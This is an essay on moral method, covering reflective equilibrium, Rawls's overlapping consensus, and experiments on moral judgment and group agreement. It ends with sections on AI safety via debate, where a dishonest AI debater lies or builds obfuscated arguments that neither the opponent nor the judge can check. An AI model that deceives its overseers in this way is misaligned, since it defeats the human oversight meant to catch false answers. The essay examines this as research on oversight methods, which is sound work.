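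The result also depends on the weights. If Dana gave faithfulness more than four times the weight of systematicity, keeping all three judgments as separate principles would score higher than adopting claim 4. The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that the method only reshuffles a person's initial prejudices. Beisbart and colleagues reply that how conservative the method is depends on the weights, which earlier writers never specified. This is a fair answer to Brandt, but it means two people can follow the method and still disagree about whether Dana has finished.

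Beisbart and colleagues ran the program from 500 random sets of commitments on a topic with seven claims, and 95% of the runs ended in a state with the highest possible total, which the program was built to reach. In 75% of those, the theory also implied all of the commitments and nothing else, which they call full equilibrium. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared four versions of the model over a much wider range of settings. They drew no general conclusion about how well any version performs because the results depended so heavily on the settings. None of these tests measures whether the final commitments are true, because the program contains no moral facts to compare them with.

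### More than one equilibrium

Rawls accepted that even one person might be able to reach several equilibria. Freivogel's simulations suggest how often this could happen. Of 26,000 runs, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, and in 10,440 of those (77%) it was the only one the program could reach from that starting point. In the rest, at least two revisions scored equally well at some stage, and the final view depended on which one the program selected.

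In another test, Freivogel took 30 randomly generated topics and started the program from every possible set of commitments on each. The method narrowed the options a good deal. On a typical topic, about 870 starting points led to full equilibrium, but they led to only about 22 different equilibria. However, on every topic those equilibria between them contained every claim and also its negation. So whatever the claim, some starting point led to an equilibrium that included it, and another led to one that rejected it. Freivogel does not think this makes the method worthless, partly because real people can reconsider when they learn that others have ended up elsewhere, and the simulated ones cannot. (Whether people who do this would come to agree is a separate matter. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found it surprisingly hard to get a simulated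 community to settle on a few equilibria.)

McPherson's *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium* raises a related problem about wide equilibrium. A person could hear the arguments in a vast number of orders, and the order may affect which ones they accept. If it does, there may be no fact about what Dana would believe after considering everything, only about what she would believe after considering it in a particular order.

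Beisbart and Brun reply that this is true of any account of justification. People with limited time have to decide which conflict to deal with first, and sometimes the reasons on two sides are equally good. They give the example of physicists who face rival solutions to the measurement problem in quantum mechanics, each better than the others in some respects. T. M. Scanlon, another defender of the method, suggests that a person who meets someone with a different equilibrium should find where they diverged and ask who made the better choice there. If both choices still look sound, he is willing to say that both views are justified.

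These are good replies to the question of whether Dana is justified, but they don't help much with whether she is right. Two incompatible views can both be in equilibrium, just as both can survive debate, so we need to know how much more often correct views reach equilibrium or survive debate than incorrect ones do.

A constructivist who thinks that reflective equilibrium is the procedure that makes moral views correct faces a different problem. Dana and the Texan might then both be correct while contradicting each other, unless correctness is relative to a person's starting point. Wright and Harth faced the same difficulty with two opposed views that both last for ever.

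### Confidence and credibility

Brandt's best-known objection, from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), is about the judgments that go into the process. Dana starts from judgments she is confident of, but nobody has given a reason to think that her more confident judgments are more credible. If they aren't, she may end up with beliefs that fit together perfectly but are false.

One reply is that beliefs become more credible when they support one another, but this is true only if they have some credibility to begin with. Suppose one of ten people committed a crime, and two witnesses independently name the same suspect. If each witness is right half the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random, their agreement raises the probability that the suspect is guilty from 50%, with one witness, to 90%. If both are just guessing, it stays at 10%. Beisbart and Brun accept this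 point, which they trace to the philosophers Nelson Goodman and Israel Scheffler. Beisbart and Brun's version of the method requires some of the final commitments to be credible independently of how well they fit with the rest.

They add that normal people can tell reasonably well which of their commitments are credible, and that anyone who isn't a sceptic about justification in general has to assume this. The assumption is easy to accept for memory and eyesight, which we can check in many ways, but harder to accept for evaluative judgments because of the calibration problem Cummins raised. Dana's judgments also differ from the witnesses' statements in that they fit together partly because she changed some of them to make them fit. We would be much less impressed by two witnesses who had changed their statements to make them agree.

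Scanlon thinks critics like Brandt pay too much attention to the starting judgments and too little to the process, in which people learn more about their judgments and may revise them. The process can expose mistakes, for instance if Dana believes that fish feel no pain and then encounters biological evidence that they do. But if her beliefs contradict each other, she can restore consistency by giving up the true one.

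Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) push the objection further in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?*. They imagine a person who judges, calmly and with full information, that killing people at random is morally required. Nothing in Rawls's conditions excludes this judgment, and if it fits with the person's other beliefs, the person can hold it in perfect equilibrium. Carl Knight answers that a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism might follow scientific procedure and reach absurd conclusions, and we wouldn't blame the procedure. Beisbart and Brun similarly say that no account of justification can turn bad inputs into good results. They add that people who start with bad inputs may never reach equilibrium.

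In practice, someone who favoured random killing would almost certainly have other attitudes that conflict with it, such as a wish not to be killed. The example still shows that the method relies on people having mostly decent judgments to begin with. Knight's comparison with creationism also leaves out the fact that other scientists can show the creationist fossils, whereas we can offer someone who favours killing only further moral judgments, which they may not share.

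The gambler's fallacy, a mistake real people make, shows the same difference. Some people think black becomes more likely after a run of reds on a roulette wheel, and McPherson notes that some of them may still think so after reflection. Beisbart and Brun reply that probability theory is a relevant background theory, and that anyone justified in accepting it can use it to see the mistake. Dana has no comparably secure theory for deciding between Norcross and Cohen.

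Rawls once avoided the question of moral truth by calling the method "a kind of psychology", which describes people's moral outlooks without assuming that there are objective moral truths. McPherson objects that most moral philosophers want to know what is right, and that describing their own outlook only postpones that question. Beisbart and Brun argue instead that the method aims at understanding a subject through a good theory, that truth is only one of several goals for such a theory, and that a moral principle might be accepted partly because it is easy to apply. This may be the most defensible version of reflective equilibrium, but it gives up much of the claim that equilibrium is evidence that a view is true.

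### Experiments on the judgments people start from

Brandt's question about credibility is partly empirical. If moral judgments change with things that everyone agrees are irrelevant, they can't be very reliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether this happens in 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy (including 104 professors specialising in ethics) and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

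Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem in random order, on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. In one version, someone flips a switch to divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In the other, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or by pulling a lever that drops a person into it. Participants then chose between two responses to a disaster. In one case, a disease was expected to kill 800 people, and participants could save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some read how many people would be saved and others read how many would die, although the numbers were equivalent. People usually prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

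Order and wording swayed the philosophers as much as the other academics, and reflection did not help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering, but the effects were no smaller in this group. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they knew the problems well, had expertise on them or already had a stable opinion. Fifteen seconds is far less than the years a philosopher might spend reaching equilibrium, but some of these participants had presumably spent years on these problems.

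Schwitzgebel and Cushman's earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), is more troubling for reflective equilibrium because the order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers accepted. People who judged the pushing case first were more likely to treat it and the switch case alike. Philosophers who saw the cases in that order were also less likely to accept the doctrine of double effect, on which killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. A philosopher who checked only whether their judgments and principle fitted together would have found nothing wrong. The evidence on principles is tentative, though, because order affected philosophers' views on two of the three principles tested and other academics' views only on the third.

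According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgments about such cases. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists showed some of the biases too but had a slight advantage in some cases, so expertise may help a little.

A Swedish experiment suggests that people may not keep track of their own moral judgments. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 passers-by to rate their agreement with moral statements on a clipboard. One statement was that an action can be morally permissible even if it might harm the innocent. When participants turned the page, a hidden patch of glue pulled away a slip of paper, leaving two statements with the opposite meaning beside their original ratings.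 The experimenters then asked them to explain their answers. 69% of participants failed to notice at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally at least once for the opposite of their original answer. Hall and his colleagues call this effect choice blindness.

Members of the same research group later found a similar effect with political opinions, in two experiments with 140 and 232 people. Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. Their opinions moved towards the false answers, and the change was still there a week later. It was larger among those asked to give arguments for the answers. This matters for debate as well as for private reflection, because it suggests that defending a view can make people believe it even if they did not hold it before.

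The experiment mostly counts against treating a quick answer to an abstract question as a considered judgment. Philosophers sometimes rely on such answers, especially when they say that a principle seems plausible in itself. The experiment doesn't show that people have no real moral convictions. Many participants caught at least one of the reversals, and a general statement about harming the innocent is easier to misremember than one's opinion of Fred.

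Conversely, people can keep a judgment after losing every argument for it. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy (2000) interviewed 30 American students about several stories. In one, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and are glad they did. Most students condemned this. The interviewer then countered their reasons, for example by pointing out that there was no risk of pregnancy. Many students ran out of reasons but did not change their minds, and some admitted that they couldn't explain why it was wrong. Haidt and colleagues called this moral dumbfounding and took it to show that many moral judgments come from intuition and that the reasons come afterwards.

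Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) challenged that interpretation in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*. They found that many people did not believe that the siblings would come to no harm. If so, these people had a reason for their judgment, even though the interviewer had told them to assume no harm. The original study had also never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2017) ran new interviews and computer-based versions, and found that some people do say they have no reasons or simply repeat that the act is wrong. In a later study, they found that people who appealed to harm often did not apply the same principle to other cases, which suggests that some of these reasons were rationalizations. The effect is probably real but less common than the original interviews suggested.

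A dumbfounded person may still be reasonable. In reflective equilibrium, a considered judgment can count for something without an argument behind it, and few of us would start approving of Fred because we couldn't explain what is wrong with him. But it is hard for an observer to tell whether someone is holding on to a sound judgment or a prejudice. If a moral view survives debate because its audience would never have given it up, its survival is weak evidence that it is correct.

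### Whether the method is empty

Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium can accept all of these findings. They can treat the psychology of moral judgment as one more background theory, and tell Dana to give less weight to any judgment that changes with the order of the examples. They can handle an argument by Peter Singer the same way. Singer thinks we object more to pushing a man off a footbridge than to diverting a trolley because our ancestors evolved an emotional response to violence at close quarters. He thinks it makes no moral difference that one way of killing is much older than the other. Anyone who is convinced can revise their judgment about the footbridge and still be following the method.

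Singer complains that this makes the method close to vacuous, and McPherson develops the charge. Philosophers disagree about whether to trust judgments about far-fetched cases, whether plausible principles should override them, and whether experiments can discredit them. People look to a method to settle such disputes, but wide reflective equilibrium just adds the arguments on every side to the material they must consider, so the disputes remain unsettled.

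Scanlon says the charge is largely correct but less damaging than it sounds. The method still excludes some approaches, because nobody may declare a class of judgments justified in advance or exclude one from the start. Beisbart and Brun agree that a vague version would be uninformative, and think the remedy is to say more about how to resolve conflicts, as their formal model does. They also compare the method with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Reliabilists don't have to specify which processes are reliable, and Beisbart and Brun think a general account of justification likewise doesn't have to specify which moral judgments to trust.

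That seems right as a defence of a theory of justification, but it makes equilibrium less useful as a check on debate. If wide equilibrium means that a person has considered every reasonable argument and still finds the view acceptable, it is much like surviving a very long debate inside one person's head. Someone who cites both survival in debate and wide reflective equilibrium in support of a view may be counting much of the same evidence twice.

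### What an opponent adds

A live opponent can still improve on that private debate by supplying new arguments and looking for conflicts the person would rather ignore. The philosopher Catherine Elgin warns that a set of beliefs may fit together only because its holder has disregarded whatever doesn't fit. Norcross, for example, will ask Dana how pigs differ from dogs, a question she may never ask herself.

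Alice Baderin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that philosophers' judgments about cases are rarely independent of their principles. A long-time utilitarian will tend to judge each new case in utilitarian terms, so the fit between that person's judgments and principles does little to support the principles. Members of the public who have no theory to defend may provide a better test. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit tried something similar in their work on disadvantage, interviewing disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revising their theory in response.

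Debating an opponent cannot remove every weakness of private reflection. The person and the opponent may share a prejudice, and the opponent also affects the order in which the person hears the arguments. Norcross describes Fred's basement before he turns to the supermarket, whereas a defender of meat eating would probably begin with a family dinner. If Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results also apply to the ethics of eating meat, Dana's verdict and the principle she adopts to explain it could depend partly on whom she heard first.

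## Overlapping consensus: agreement from different starting points

Dana and the Texan could each reach reflective equilibrium and still disagree about meat. People who disagree this deeply about morality and religion still have to live under the same laws, so Rawls later asked what could justify a country's basic institutions to all of them. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, argues that no religion or complete moral philosophy could provide that justification. People who are free to think for themselves will go on disagreeing about such doctrines, and only an oppressive government could make everyone share one. He hopes for an overlapping consensus, in which people with opposed moral and religious outlooks accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons.

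These principles cover only a society's main institutions, such as its constitution, basic rights and economic system. They leave most questions about how to live, presumably including whether to buy meat, to each citizen. Rawls builds them from ideas he thinks are already familiar in democracies, such as the idea that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens. He wants the institutions to be legitimate and to keep people's willing support across generations. As Kędziora explains, Rawls thinks political power is legitimate only if its use follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse.

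Rawls claims that his principles are reasonable and avoids claiming that they are true. He wants to treat philosophical disputes the way a tolerant state treats religious ones, since a state can tolerate many religions without holding that none of them is true. A Catholic may think the principles are true because they follow from God's law, while an expressivist may think that no moral principle describes a fact. Both can support the principles, but one of them could not accept the public case for them if it included a theory of moral truth. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) therefore proposes that arguments about fundamental political questions should appeal to what is reasonable for citizens in general, and not to anyone's complete doctrine.

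Rawls says some people might think that a thoughtful consensus on political principles is enough to show that those principles are true, or at least very probably true. He doesn't draw this conclusion himself, because his purpose doesn't require it and it might make agreement harder to reach. Individual citizens can draw it if their own outlook allows.

The agreement he has in mind is demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls it *full* reflective equilibrium, which is general as well as wide, meaning that everyone's considered judgments support the same political conception. Dana and the Texan could be in full equilibrium about the constitution and still disagree about animals.

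### Three reasons for religious toleration

Rawls illustrates the idea with three people who all support freedom of religion:

- A religious believer thinks that faith itself requires toleration, for instance because faith is worthless unless people come to it freely.
- A follower of Kant or Mill supports toleration because people should direct their own lives.
- A third person has no complete moral system, but thinks that fair cooperation and mutual respect between citizens normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

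Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it suits them. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. If they tolerated each other, it was because neither side could win. Rawls distinguishes the two kinds of agreement by asking whether a group would still support toleration if it became dominant. The three people in his example would, unlike the sixteenth-century churches.

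He doubts that every familiar moral theory passes this test. A utilitarian might find that suppressing a small sect would increase total welfare, and would then have a reason to stop tolerating it. Rawls hopes that utilitarians can interpret their theory in a way that avoids this.

The test is useful because it exposes agreement that depends on the balance of power. It doesn't show whether people's sincere reasons are good, since a group could support an unjust principle on moral grounds and keep supporting it after taking power.

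### Acceptance and acceptability

Habermas made a related objection in an exchange with Rawls that began in 1995. He thinks Rawls blurs the difference between accepting a principle and having good reason to accept it. Discussing the exchange in *Political Theory and Social Practices*, Gledhill (2010) quotes Habermas as saying that an overlapping consensus would be "merely an index of the utility" of Rawls's theory. If everyone accepts toleration, society will probably be more peaceful, but people might accept it because they are tired of fighting or their schools taught them to.

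Rawls replied by dividing justification into three stages. The first, which he calls *pro tanto* justification, uses only political values, so other values could still outweigh it. His own argument at this stage relies on the original position, an imagined choice in which people select principles for their society without knowing their religion, wealth or talents. Someone who might turn out to belong to a small sect has a strong reason to choose freedom of religion.

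In the second stage, full justification, each citizen works out whether the principles fit the rest of what they believe. A religious citizen might check them against their faith, and a Kantian against Kant's philosophy. Citizens reach the third stage, public justification, when all reasonable citizens have done this and know that the others have too. Because the principles came first, they are not a bargain between the existing outlooks. Rawls says a society of this kind has "stability for the right reasons".

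This answers part of the objection, because tired enemies who merely put up with each other would not get through the second stage. Habermas still objected that citizens at the third stage can see that others endorse the principles but can't assess their religious or philosophical reasons for doing so. He called the result a "lucky convergence" of outlooks. He thinks citizens should work out principles together and accept them for the same reasons, as his discourse ethics requires.

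Kędziora agrees with Habermas and adds that agreement for different reasons may be superficial. A follower of Mill and a Catholic might both endorse Rawls's principles, then find when applying them to abortion that they had understood the principles differently.

Gledhill defends Rawls by arguing that the original position gives citizens a shared moral standpoint, so the consensus is more than a coincidence between private opinions. In a later essay, *Procedure in Substance and Substance in Procedure* (2011), Gledhill also complains that Habermas leaves Rawls no acceptable option, objecting both when Rawls relies on people's agreement and when Rawls's principles seem detached from real institutions.

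In another defence, *A defence of public reason* (Yalcin 2015) argues that the consensus shows only that citizens could give priority to the demands of justice without abandoning their own outlooks. It was never supposed to show that the principles are correct. That would keep acceptance distinct from acceptability, but the case for the principles would then have to come almost entirely from the first stage.

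### Whether Rawls can avoid claiming truth

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *Facing Diversity* (1990) that Rawls can't avoid claims about truth, because anyone who recommends a theory of justice is recommending it as the right one. If Rawls recommends his theory because it would bring stability and unity, he must think it true that these are good reasons to adopt it. *Public Reason as a Basis of Political Culture in Liberal Democracies* summarises Raz as concluding that such a theory must rest on some objective values.

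A defender of Rawls can distinguish what someone believes from what they offer as a shared basis for argument. A judge may think a law is just and still cite only the statute in a ruling. *A Defense of Truth-Abstinence in Political Liberalism* similarly argues that Rawls's position survives criticisms, including Raz's, that assume a link between political justification and truth. Edenberg (2025), in *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence*, thinks supporters of Rawls also have good reasons to take no position on how much disagreement should weaken a person's confidence in their beliefs.

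In 1998 David Estlund, who is otherwise sympathetic to Rawls, raised a problem that is harder to avoid. Rawls requires political principles to be acceptable to all reasonable people, but why should their acceptance matter and not some other group's? The fact that all reasonable people accept this requirement doesn't answer the question, because other groups could say the same about themselves. Suppose the slaveholders of 1845 had required laws to be acceptable to all "civilised" people, and counted as civilised only those who approved of slavery and of this requirement. Everyone civilised in this sense would have accepted the requirement too.

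Rawls can't explain why his own requirement is better just by reporting who accepts it. Estlund concludes that Rawls must claim that at least this one principle is true, though he can leave open the truth of much else. This seems right, and it is a modest concession for a political theory. But it means that one moral claim has to be correct before the consensus can have any authority, so the consensus can't establish that the claim is correct.

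### Objectors who don't count

Rawls's use of "reasonable" also matters because it determines whose objections count. Larmore (1999), in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, separates two meanings of the word. In one sense, reasonable people think and argue in good faith and reason as well as they can. Larmore says that such people tend to disagree more about the good life the more they discuss it, so a consensus among them about it would be striking. In Rawls's sense, reasonable people are morally committed to finding fair terms of cooperation and keeping to them. It is less surprising if people who already share that commitment agree that they should not persecute each other.

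In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls says that his theory does not engage with people who reject constitutional democracy and the reciprocity behind it, such as those who see politics as a struggle to win the world for the whole truth. Their rejection of his principles therefore doesn't count against the principles. He isn't proposing to silence anyone, however. His limits on public argument apply to judges, officials and candidates for office, and to citizens when they vote on fundamental questions, but not to discussion in churches, universities or the press.

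Excluding people who want to persecute their neighbours may be fair, since it would be odd to give them a veto over religious freedom. But it affects how much support the remaining agreement can provide. Suppose a woman is sure that one of three outlooks is correct. She gives a 40% probability to a religion that teaches toleration, 35% to Kant's moral philosophy, and 25% to a religion that requires the state to suppress false belief. The first two support toleration and the third opposes it, so she should be 75% confident that toleration is right. She doesn't have to decide between the first two, which is a benefit of agreement from different premises.

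If she now excludes the third outlook as unreasonable, everyone left agrees. But her confidence should stay at 75% unless she has a reason to think the third outlook is wrong. She may well have one, for instance that it fails to respect people as equals. That reason would raise her confidence, and the agreement among those who remain would add nothing. Larmore similarly argues that the whole theory's commitment to finding principles people can reasonably accept rests on respect for persons, which is more fundamental than any principle they go on to agree on.

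Agreement on something the test doesn't require would be more informative. If people who shared only a commitment to fairness all arrived at the same rule for distributing income, that would call for an explanation. However, Rawls came to expect them to favour a family of liberal conceptions of justice, so he did not predict agreement at that level of detail.

The test may also have to exclude more people than it first seems. Leland and van Wietmarschen argue in *Reasonableness, Intellectual Modesty, and Reciprocity in Political Justification* that it must demand a high degree of intellectual modesty, because citizens would otherwise lack a sufficient motive to keep their religious and philosophical convictions out of political deliberation. Thoughtful people who are confident in their religion or philosophy might then fail the test, though their objections are among those most worth hearing.

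### When agreement from different premises is evidence

Some of the best examples of agreement from different premises come from science. In the early twentieth century the physicist Jean Perrin compared estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. The estimates came from methods as different as watching tiny grains jitter in water, studying the blue of the sky and measuring radioactivity, and they roughly agreed. This agreement would be hard to explain if molecules did not exist.

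Moral outlooks could converge for a similar reason. A religious believer and a Kantian can't both be right about everything, but perhaps both see that persecution is wrong more clearly than they see why it is wrong. Anyone who explains their agreement this way has to rule out at least three other explanations.

Two sides may agree as a compromise because neither can get what it wants, and their agreement then reflects their relative strength. A good way to detect this is to ask, as Rawls does, what a group would do if it became dominant, although nobody can answer with much confidence until the group has had power.

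A shared culture may also explain the agreement. Rawls takes his principles from ideas that are already part of democratic life, and he expects many citizens to value their institutions before asking how these fit with their religion or philosophy. If they later find a conflict, he thinks they may well revise the religion or philosophy. This makes a consensus more stable, but it also means that the different outlooks agree partly because people have adjusted their outlooks to fit the principles. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the principles are correct.

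Rawls mentions Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council as an example of a religion that can support constitutional democracy. In 1864 Pope Pius IX's *Syllabus of Errors* had condemned the view that Catholicism should no longer be the only religion of the state. In 1965 the council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom. John Courtney Murray, an American Jesuit who had argued for years that Catholics could accept the religious freedom in the US constitution, helped draft the declaration. So the Catholic and liberal arguments for toleration were not independent. The Church's change of mind may still be evidence that toleration is right, because Catholics could learn from seeing how religious freedom worked in practice. But it is weaker evidence than if theologians who knew nothing of liberal societies had reached the same conclusion.

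The remaining explanation is vagueness. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to make animals suffer unnecessarily. A utilitarian may accept this because suffering is bad, a Christian because God entrusted animals to human care, and a follower of Kant because cruelty to animals makes people crueller to each other. Britain's Animal Welfare Act of 2006 makes it an offence to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering, but intensive farming is still legal there. Norcross and a pig farmer can both support this rule because they interpret "unnecessary" differently. Even if their agreement is sincere and comes from different premises, it does not support either side's view of factory farms. To find out whether people agree on more than the wording, one has to ask them about particular cases.

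### How groups reach moral agreement

Experiments can show what tends to happen when people try to agree on a moral question, even if nobody knows the right answer. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2019) studied live audiences in two countries, with 3,288 people in one study and 582 in the other. Participants first judged on their own how acceptable a controversial action was in each of several scenarios. They then discussed in groups of three whether they could agree on a rating.

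The groups that agreed often included people who were unsure of their extreme opinions and one person who was confident in a moderate opinion. The researchers called these confident moderates "confident grays" and found that they had the most influence on the group's rating, apparently because they mediated. The researchers did not control who was confident, so the study can't establish that adding such a person to a group would produce agreement, but it does suggest that agreement can depend on who is in the group. Moderates are valuable to a group that needs a decision, but that doesn't make their views more likely to be correct. In a debate between an abolitionist and a slaveholder, for example, a confident moderate might have proposed that owners treat enslaved people more kindly.

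*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator that researchers at Google DeepMind named the Habermas Machine. It used a version of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model that far more capable models have since replaced. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted many possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and selected one by simulating an election. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

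The experiments involved 5,734 people. When participants compared the system's statements with ones by human mediators, they preferred the system's 56% of the time, and they rated the system's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' opinions tended to move closer together, and a measure of agreement rose by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements included points from people who disagreed with the majority, as well as the majority's opinion. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

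These results are encouraging for anyone who wants divided groups to find common ground. But Habermas, after whom the system is named, wanted people to convince each other with reasons, whereas these participants wrote to a machine and judged the text it produced. The system also didn't check their factual claims. It selected statements it predicted people would endorse, so a statement that appealed to a shared mistake could have done as well as one that corrected it.

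## Why debate between AI systems is supposed to favour the truth

An AI system that picks the statements people are most likely to endorse may not correct people's mistakes. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose using AI systems to expose mistakes instead. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, and a person who knows less than either of them decides which won.

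The proposal addresses a problem with training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, as developers often do. A system trained this way learns to give answers that people rate highly, but on a hard question the raters may miss a subtle flaw and reward the flawed answer. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be mistaken, so the first system needs a chance to reply. Continuing this exchange leads to a debate.

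### The debate game

Both systems see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The winner's gain equals the loser's loss. The systems choose their own answers, which may be the same. They can be copies of one model, which makes them equally able. Their reward depends only on the judge's decision, so a system will learn to be honest only if honesty wins.

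*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One system, Alice, writes a large change to a company's program, and the other, Bob, reviews it. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice goes through the function step by step and argues that the value is right. Bob disputes one step, where the function relies on a library (code that somebody else wrote), and says that the library doesn't behave as Alice claims. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob answers that the documentation describes a different version from the one the company runs. The judge can look up which version the company runs, and so decide who is right without reading most of the program.

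The judge has checked only one point, but the result may be evidence about the rest of Alice's work. If Bob is a capable reviewer who wants to win, he will have attacked the weakest part, so if that attack fails, the rest is probably sound. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves, but can count the score at the end and infer who is probably the stronger player.

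### Why lying is supposed to be harder than refuting a lie

The proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the side defending the true answer has an advantage over an equally able opponent (the "truth advantage"). Without it, true and false answers would win equally often, and winning would be no evidence that an answer is true.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a game for three people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see, and each may reveal a single pixel. Suppose the photograph shows a cat. The honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit this, so he says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest debater replies that a blade of grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, where there is no green. Each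 lie commits the liar to further claims about the picture, until one of them conflicts with a pixel that the honest debater can reveal. The honest side usually won in informal games, but that doesn't show how often judges reach the truth in proper experiments.

The rules also help the honest side. In competitive debating, a speaker who leaves an argument unanswered loses credit, so speakers can gain by making many weak arguments quickly. In debate between AI systems, a debater can win by showing that one of the opponent's arguments is misleading. A debater may also say that a question is too hard to answer, but has to defend that claim like any other.

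Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the assumption holds for a given kind of question. It could fail if one debater is so much more capable that it can tell lies the other can't refute. It could also fail because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, or because the honest debater may need a premise that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects.

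### What a judge with little time can decide

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human judge with a computer program that can make only quick checks, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Working alone, the program can answer only fairly easy questions. If it is given a proposed solution to check, it can deal with harder ones, just as a person who can't solve a large sudoku can still check a completed grid. If two perfect players debate in front of it, it can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time.

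Debates and PSPACE problems have the same structure. In a debate of two statements, Alice can be sure of winning if she can say something for which the judge will side with her whatever Bob replies. In a longer debate, she needs an opening statement that leaves her an answer to every reply Bob could make, and so on to the end. Every PSPACE problem can take this form, with a suitable judge and a manageable number of turns.

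Counting prime numbers shows how it works. Suppose Alice falsely says that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her figures must add up to 26. She says 15 below 50, which is true, and 11 from 50 to 99, which is false. Bob picks the upper half and she has to divide it again:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
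| 0–99 | 26 | 25 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 10 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 4 |
| 88–99 | 3 | 2 |
| 94–99 | 2 | 1 |
| 97–99 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

After seven divisions of the range, Alice has to claim that 99 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 9 × 11. The judge has only added a few numbers and checked whether one number is prime. For a range of a billion numbers, about thirty divisions would be enough. If Alice had said 25, she could have given true figures at every stage, and Bob could not have won.

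*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little the judge needs to read. Alice writes out a whole calculation, and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. If the calculation has a million elementary steps, the judge has to read only about 23 bits of the debate's record, most of which give the location of the step Bob chose.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity theory an analogy, and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to be the more serious problem.

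### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half contains the error. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest debater can often prevent an opponent from locating the error. They ran debates between people about physics problems, and the dishonest side could build a long argument in which a few steps were wrong. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither could tell where the argument failed. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

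Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice argues that the number has no prime factor below some point and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but her opponent, Bob, would have to find a factor to say which, and that could take far more computing power than either of them has. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick. They could not find a similar way to recognise the obfuscated arguments about physics, because honest arguments were also long and complicated and depended on every step.

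Checking steps at random doesn't help much. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a single error. A judge who checks 100 of them will miss the error 90% of the time, while a sound argument will always pass. The likelihood ratio is 100 ÷ 90, or about 1.1, so passing would raise confidence in the argument from 30% to only 32%. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can provide good evidence that an argument is correct only if the argument is short enough to search for errors or robust enough that only many errors would make it wrong.

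One response is to make the debaters write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). An honest debater can then win without enormous computing power. But in the software example, Alice would have to document every piece of the program fully enough to answer each plausible criticism in advance, and much of the appeal of debate was that nobody had to do this.

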